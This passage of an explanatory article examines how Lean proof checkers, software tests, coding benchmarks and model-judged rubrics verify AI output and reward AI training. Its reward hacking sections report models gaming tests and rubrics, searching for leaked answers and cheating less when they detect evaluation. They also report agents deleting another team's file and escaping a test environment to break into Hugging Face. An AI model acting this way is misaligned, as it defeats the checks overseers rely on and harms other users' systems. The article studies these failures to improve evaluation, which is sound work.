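Alpöge guided the search rather than leaving Claude to run until Lean accepted a proof. By Alpöge's account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Quanta Magazine's observation that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, while most of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October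 came from a single prompt.

These accounts don't show whether Lean helped find the ideas, but it must have helped write them down. The code has 175,187 modules, averaging about 97 lines each. If each module independently had a 99.9% chance of being right when first written, the chance that all of them were right would be about 1 in 10⁷⁶. Somebody or something had to compile modules, read the errors and fix them many times over, so the checker helped produce the proof as well as certify it.

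Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes full details of how it trains its leading models, and neither has disclosed how much practice on machine-checked proofs contributed to any of these four results.

### What an accepted proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check that the statement is the one intended. If the definition of an odd number above had read n = 2k, Lean would have accepted a proof that 6 is odd. Buzzard gives the example of a one-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The line looks right, but whole numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it is false.

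A Lean expert would spot that slip at once, but some statements are much longer than one line. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because the library doesn't yet contain the right definitions. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the crucial ones. He writes that the best evidence for the statement being right is that the AI system proved it.

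This is less circular than it sounds. The theorem is that every group of a certain kind is on a list, so if the code had left one off by mistake, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But the proof doesn't rule out the opposite mistake, because a definition that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October release had 722 papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290 cases (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covers a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code in these cases covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper with a Lean file could easily assume that it does.

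A correct formal proof of a true statement doesn't show that the written argument is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product is −1 and the original expression is 1. The model was asked to put the argument into Lean. It used the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the corrected proof.

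They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, released in September. At one point the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. They say only that the Lean code can't show the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. This doesn't affect the main theorem, but other mathematicians want to reuse the intermediate results and need to know which version they can trust.

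Lean also doesn't check credit. It can trace which library theorems a proof depends on, but not whose idea the proof was. Douglas and colleagues found that the earlier work on which the Yang–Mills construction rests "is not properly credited". Similarly, the mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) wrote that the first version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper had no citations to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and that OpenAI added them in an update. This problem could get worse because people can now use a formal proof to claim a theorem before they have written it up, a use of Lean that the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes as a "time-stamp".

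Lean confirms a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way as a proof that 7 is odd. People have to judge whether a theorem matters and whether its proof contains an idea that others can use. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to validate and clarify a difficult new proof, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts. The Riemann proof has so far been validated but not clarified. Le Fil IA reports in *« C’était une blague »* (2026) that Alpöge admits the code is full of junk but points out that it compiles. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI in their field but warn that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

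### Cheap checks and hard searches

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One rational solution is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point leads to another, x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000, and repeating such constructions gives infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions needed to produce infinite families in this way. This curve has rank 1.

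A claim that a curve has high rank can be checked quickly, with little room for dispute. Someone who says that a curve has rank at least 32 can supply 32 solutions. A computer then takes moments to substitute each one into the equation and calculate a determinant, a single number that is non-zero only if the solutions are independent.

Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The record had previously risen by only one in eighteen years. The searches used a technique that the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, and a better search of this kind can't settle the question, because each curve it finds shows only that any limit must be at least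 as high as that curve's rank.

Finding elliptic curves of high rank has remained hard even though checking a candidate takes little computation, because searchers have no good way to tell when a failed candidate was close. Curves with unusually many solutions in certain simplified number systems tend to have high rank, but this hint is only statistical, and high ranks are extremely rare.

### Successes without a count of failures

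OpenAI's October release contains hundreds of results, but the success rate depends on how many problems the company tried. Hundreds of results would be a high success rate out of 1,000 problems, but less than 1% out of 100,000. If the rate was that low, the solved problems may share some feature unrelated to checking. AlphaEvolve's developers reported trying it on over 50 mathematical problems, where it matched the best known answer in about 75% and beat it in about 20%. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath also provide a success rate, because their problems are fixed in advance.

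The Riemann hypothesis is a partial exception. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that one could previously suspect AI of solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Nobody picked this problem after the fact, since people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. That is a good answer to the suspicion, but it doesn't show how often AI can solve such problems, because P versus NP has been on the same lists for as long and remains open.

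Yudkowsky goes further and expects the methods to generalise to anything one can definitely test. The case reports are much weaker evidence for this broader claim. They all come from a subject with exact definitions, an enormous written literature and no need for physical experiments, and any of these could account for part of the progress. For the four results of late 2026, the published accounts don't show whether a checker helped to find the main ideas or only certified them. An AI lab could measure the checker's contribution by running one model on the same list of open problems with and without access to Lean, and publishing the failures too.

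## Software in use, where tests are cheap but incomplete

A software test checks what a program does only on the inputs somebody chose, whereas a proof checker confirms every step of a proof. For example, testing a function that sorts customers' names on three names takes a fraction of a second, but the function can pass even if it loses duplicate names or takes an hour on a long list. The test also doesn't show whether another programmer could read the code. Programming is therefore a middle case, where checks are fast and objective but cover only part of what the user wants.

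### From bug report to benchmark

A software project keeps its code and the history of changes to it in a repository. On the website GitHub, users report bugs as "issues". A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and may merge into the main code. The pull request often includes tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

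Each fixed bug thus provides a problem, a solution and a check. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, collects such problems from 12 Python repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. A program then runs the tests that the fix should make pass, along with regression tests, which passed before and should still pass. The model solves the problem only if its change passes all the tests.

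*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how companies also use real repositories to train models, building reinforcement learning environments that treat a passing test suite as the reward. This takes little extra work because the projects' programmers have already written the tests. But they wrote each test to check a particular change, and a test that fits its author's solution can reject another correct one.

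### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Some of the original SWE-bench problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and in August 2024 published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a model. The leading models solved roughly half of the problems in early 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026, but only six points of that rise came in the last six months.

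OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems.

| Flaw | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that are missing from the description | 49 | 35.5% |
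| Tests check for features that are missing from the description | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

One problem was to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another problem, the original pull request fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

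The 59.4% rate applies only to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 problems have flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated the share at 5% to 10%. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, barely above the score the leading model had already reached.

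Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, with 15 turns for each problem. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so another model checked that its questions didn't reveal too much. The results show that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but not how many.

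These two faults make a score hard to interpret. Strict tests fail correct solutions, which lowers the score, but a model that remembers the original fix scores higher because it knows the names those tests require. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

That recommendation did not last. The leading pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249 broken. Some tests were again too strict. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did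 so in 4.1%.

A model with an 80.3% pass rate passes 587 tasks. The engineers considered all but 482 of the benchmark's tasks broken, so at least 105 of those passes were on tasks they had judged broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and called for experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes an easier remedy, which is to publish every leaderboard with an audit trail. The trail would list known flaws, hidden requirements and checks for leaked answers, and include a second score on a cleaner subset. Overly strict tests may matter less in training than in benchmarks, because models can often learn even when some correct solutions are rejected, while each false rejection distorts a benchmark's result.

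### What maintainers would merge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with human judgment twice. In 2025, its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. In the larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests.

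The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, which shows that human review is a noisy verifier too. METR therefore scored the models relative to that 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

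Some of the rejected changes passed the tests even though they didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't check. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers accepted stayed nearly the same, but many more changes passed the tests and fell short only on quality.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular change deserved merging, and a change that fails an unfair test can still be bad. METR's estimate is also very rough because it covers only 27 issues.

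METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to meet the maintainers' standard. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old. The evidence that the gap was widening is also weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' approval, but the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that led the field when they were released.

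### Grading for a merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built the maintainers' question into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines several kinds of verifier:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
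| Does the change work? | Tests, which a language model can adapt to the names used in the solution |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's formatting rules? | The project's own build and style commands |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the bug? | A run of those tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does it alter only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model judge |
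| Is the code well designed and readable? | A model judge with a written criterion |

Adapting the tests deals with cases like `get_annotation`, where a correct solution fails because of a name. The model judges also make errors, but they can assess qualities that tests can't.

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer would not merge a change that fails it, or a non-blocker. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change receives the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

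In one task, agents had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

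Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, keeps this method but adds larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Some of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

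An overall score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the changes cleared every blocker, because failed changes score zero and no change can score more than 100%. It doesn't give the share that maintainers would merge, which is probably higher because many acceptable changes lose points for quality.

The new version also widened the gap between models that had scored similarly. Between version 1.1 and version 2.0, Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Broader grading may have exposed weaknesses that easier checks missed, but the tasks also grew, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

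These benchmarks also give some evidence on whether reinforcement learning improves more than a model's ability to pass tests. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that Cognition gave further reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning for coding. The resulting model scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on version 2.0, so the gain held under stricter grading. However, Cognition makes both the model and the benchmark, and a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the gain depended on correct rewards.

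The accuracy of the grading is less certain. Each task's author checks for false acceptances by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, and for false rejections by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in errors relative to other benchmarks, but they apply that figure to false acceptances in one place and to all misclassifications in another.

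A maintainer's past decision isn't a perfect standard either. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle errors in the merged versions. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

### Rebuilding a program from the finished product

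A much more complete check is possible when the user wants a copy of something that already exists. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and a company that sells a game usually ships only the instructions. Decompilation tries to recover source code from them. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026) that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to decompile commercial games. This work used to take teams of volunteers years. On 15 October, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

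*Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that decompiling games suits AI agents because a program can check the result against the original. In the strictest version, the agent compiles its source code with the compiler the game's makers used and compares the instructions one by one. If they all match, the rebuilt game behaves exactly like the original on every input, including those nobody would think to test. The comparison also shows partial progress, because the agent can see which instructions in a function still differ and work on those.

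A perfect match doesn't show that the code is clear or easy to maintain. A compiler discards comments and usually variable names, and it can turn `x + x` and `x * 2` into the same instruction. Matching code also reproduces the original's bugs, which suits someone preserving an old game but not someone trying to improve it.

Most software work has no original to copy. *FrontierCS 2*, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, falls between having an original to copy and having none. It takes 48 computer science papers with published code, deletes the part that implements each paper's main contribution, and gives agents five hours without internet access to write something better. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the researchers' code in 28 of the tasks. Models may have seen the deleted code in training,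 but repeating it would not have been enough to beat it. The original code provides a score to beat on the paper's own workloads, but beating that score doesn't show how the new code behaves on other workloads.

### Reward hacking

Gaps in a test make reward hacking possible, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

More optimisation makes a model more likely to find gaps in its tests. If one attempt in 1,000 exploits a gap by chance, ten attempts have about a 1% chance of finding it, but 10,000 attempts will almost certainly find it. Reinforcement learning can involve millions of attempts. Weak models may still miss the gaps. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models with 8 and 14 billion weights learned to exploit flawed coding tests very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits.

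Like other false acceptances, shortcuts make up a larger share of passing attempts on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. A shortcut that passes the tests in 2% of attempts accounts for about one pass in 40 if the model solves the problem properly in 80% of attempts, but two-thirds of passes if the model solves it properly in only 1%.

Gui found a similar pattern in finished models. On unseen coding problems, nearly every model tested tried to find an existing answer in its surroundings instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, but tests of finished models can't establish where the behavior came from.

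The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable rates in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the company's test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and press coverage, including InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

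| Model | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread in rates suggests that developers can greatly reduce reward hacking, but the rates don't show how, and they depend heavily on the scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark in which Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%.

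The same post gives a reason to distrust low cheating rates. In a task designed to elicit cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But if a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its measured rate will be lower than its rate in ordinary use.

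The consequences can go beyond a wrong score. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. It also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Reading what a model did reveals cheating that its score does not show. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers first inspected only those runs of OpenAI's o3 model with suspiciously high scores. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. Where scores couldn't reveal cheating, they used another model to search the runs for it. Checking for high scores and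 searching with a model both raised many false alarms.

Benchmark operators now cancel scores for cheating as well. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run earns zero if graders flag it for unfair use of the internet. In Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, a rule-based scanner and a model judge look for forbidden access to solutions, and an otherwise passing attempt scores zero if they find any. Using the same rule in training would remove the reward for detected cheating, though a model could still learn to cheat in ways the graders miss.

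Closing a loophole is more reliable than detecting when a model uses it, but a model that has already learned to look for loopholes doesn't stop immediately. Gui ran the coding problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. The models kept searching for them, moving to more specialised methods as the simpler ones failed.

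## Training experiments where no cheap check exists

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, but most requests to a language model come with neither tests nor an answer key. Checking can be hard because of cost, delay or disagreement. A specialist can mark a written answer in pharmacology, but having specialists mark millions of them would be too expensive. A forecast of next year's inflation is cheap to mark, but only after the year ends. People may also disagree about what makes a good answer, as they do about poems and sometimes medical advice. Most training experiments have tried to reduce the cost, by having a model do the marking.

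### Comparing written answers with a reference

Many exam questions have a reference answer, but a simple program can't always recognise a correct response. For example, it may treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as different answers. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, estimated that simple rules can check 60.3% of mathematics exam questions and 45.4% of questions from a wide range of subjects.

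They therefore trained a language model to make the comparison. It receives the question, the last step of the response and the reference answer, and it outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward can be this output or the probability the verifier assigns to a match, so a response with a 70% probability of matching gets 0.7. To train the verifier, Su and colleagues had a 72-billion-weight Qwen model judge 160,000 responses, then trained a 7-billion-weight model to give the same verdicts.

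The small verifier was used to train another 7-billion-weight model on 30,000 college exam questions with the multiple-choice options removed. The model's accuracy rose from 15.0% to 31.2%. A copy trained with a rule that accepted any response containing the reference text reached 24.2%.

In a separate comparison, more training data widened the gap between the verifier and the rule. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 questions raised accuracy from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. The rule makes the same mistakes repeatedly, like an answer key with errors, which may explain the decline.

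The 72-billion-weight model also graded the final tests, so the trained model could have scored well by learning that grader's quirks. However, Su and colleagues found that the grader's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86. On that scale, 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement with human experts is a stricter test. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 3,989 answers to university-level science and mathematics questions. The best verifier agreed with the experts on 89% of the answers, even though it could see the reference answers. Models trained specifically as verifiers tended to reject correct answers, while general-purpose models were more likely to accept wrong ones. Because false acceptances do more harm in training, a specialised verifier may be the better choice even when its overall accuracy is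 no higher.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, found a way to use a reference answer without comparing anything with it. The model writes out its reasoning but not its answer. A program adds the reference answer after the reasoning and calculates how probable the model considers that answer. This probability is the reward:

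reward = probability of the reference answer, given the question and the reasoning

Suppose the reference answer is 6. The model gives "6" a probability of 70% after one piece of reasoning and 10% after another, so the rewards are 0.7 and 0.1. If the model wrote its own answers and a program checked them against a key, the average rewards would be the same. But 34% of the time, both answers would be right or both would be wrong, so the two pieces of reasoning would get the same reward. Using the probability as the reward gives the better reasoning a higher reward every time.

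Training also makes the model more likely to give the reference answer, by an amount that depends on the same probability. This weighting matters when the reasoning is wrong. If the model reasons that there are 7 apples, training it to write the reference answer, "6", would teach it to ignore its own reasoning.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate model as the verifier raised it to 65.9%. The two methods performed almost equally well on smaller models, so the main advantage of this method is that developers don't need to run a second model during training.

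The method still depends on ground truth, because someone had to supply the answers to all 61,000 training questions. Those answers also had fewer than seven tokens (words or pieces of words). With a long reference answer, the reward would depend heavily on wording. If a model gave each word of a 50-word answer a probability of 80%, the whole answer would have a probability of about 1 in 70,000, and a different wording of the same facts could have a very different probability.

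### Rubrics for questions with many good answers

A good reply to a patient can take many forms, so a single reference text is a poor standard for judging one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model turn each reference answer into a rubric. They labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. The reward is the weight of the criteria a response meets, as judged by a model, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

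One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers.

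| Criterion | Weight | Long answer recommending 780 mEq | Short answer recommending 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit of 40 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
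| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The long answer recommends five times the right dose but still gets a higher reward, because the credit for its working makes up for the missing decision. The rubric also has no general criterion for false statements. If the short answer also recommended a second drug that would harm the patient, its reward would still be 0.49.

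Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards and tested them on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge sees a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
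| Judge sees a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Judge sees a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight points, and combining them added twelve. In all three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark. This worked better overall than adding up the weights, though a weighted sum makes it easier to see why an answer scored as it did.

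GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was the judge in both training and testing, so the medical scores may be higher than a better judge would give. The gains on GPQA-Diamond's science questions are more reliable because those questions have an answer key. On that test, rubric training beat training on plain marks by up to 7% in relative terms.

### Biases in model judges

Researchers have long suspected that model judges prefer long answers, but recent results are mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of them. Three of the judges clearly preferred the padded versions, Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

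Scoring models trained on human preferences also vary in how answer length affects their accuracy. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one such model chose the right answer to grade-school mathematics problems 81% of the time when that answer was concise, but only 56% when it was wordy. A much older type of model was right 50% of the time when the right answer was concise and 84% when it was wordy. Developers therefore have to test the judge they plan to use.

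Judges' preference for their own answers is more consistent. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each model gave its own medical answers with the rank outside judges gave the same answers, to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, with or without a rubric. Showing the judges who had written each answer changed the effect only slightly, so hiding the names does little to reduce it.

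The order in which answers appear can also bias a judge. Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. It also gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated the test, which shows that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

Training can amplify small weaknesses in a rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models gained rubric credit by claiming that their answers were correct, and scores fell when a judge regraded the answers after being told not to reward such claims alone. Late in one run, 41% of the groups of eight answers had full marks for every answer, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between the answers in those groups, though other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, still could.

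### Scores that rise while answers get worse

*RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained language models against one learned scoring model and graded them with another. Past a certain point, further training against the first model lowered the grade from the second. The same can happen with rubrics, even though they make the standard more explicit.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same Qwen model on medical questions with a strong judge and with a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. At regular intervals, they had three leading models from different companies check the criteria for which the Qwen model had just begun to receive credit. The share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but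 stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

The judge's most common error was to give full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving a diagnosis without the required reason for it. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training score was still rising.

Training with a stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the resulting model to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate and much wordier.

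Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the contents of the rubrics explain this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. An expert can list the facts a good answer needs, but can't list every false or useless thing a model might add.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even sharper split. Rubric training raised a small Qwen model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

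The main cause was adding up the criteria. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct decision about whether a case is an emergency, and it is far easier to produce. Length was not the main cause, because shortening the answers by 42% left the second score unchanged.

One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the bicarbonate example, suppose the correct dose, the reason for a partial correction and the warning form one group. The dangerous answer then loses its credit for the warning, and its reward falls from 0.68 to 0.51. The short answer stays at 0.49, so the dangerous answer still scores higher. In the experiment, grouping combined with explicit conditions for failing each group raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

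Models did the final grading in both experiments, even where physicians had written the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three checkers agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, so the decline is probably real. Ratings from doctors would be stronger evidence.

### Questions without an agreed answer

The decline in quality did not appear in every subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges without rubrics preferred the trained model's creative writing almost every time. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. At least one judge is a very poor guide to quality, but the comparisons alone can't show which.

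Norman and colleagues measured how much a judge's agreement with the labels depends on the type of question. The best Cohen's kappa was 0.875 on problems with objectively correct answers and 0.511 on a benchmark of human preferences. Disagreement among people may explain some of this difference, since no judge can agree with two people who prefer different answers.

Developers can spend more to make checking cheaper and can wait for slow results, but neither resolves a disagreement about values. A developer has to choose whose preferences to use, and the reward then measures how well the model satisfies those people. That may be the right standard for a writing assistant, but it is a weaker one for medical advice.

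### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Developers could avoid many of these problems if training on mathematics also made models better at conversation. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were scored against an answer key, and others by a learned scoring model that never saw a reference answer. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the conversation benchmarks in the table, measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's response to another model's.

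| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
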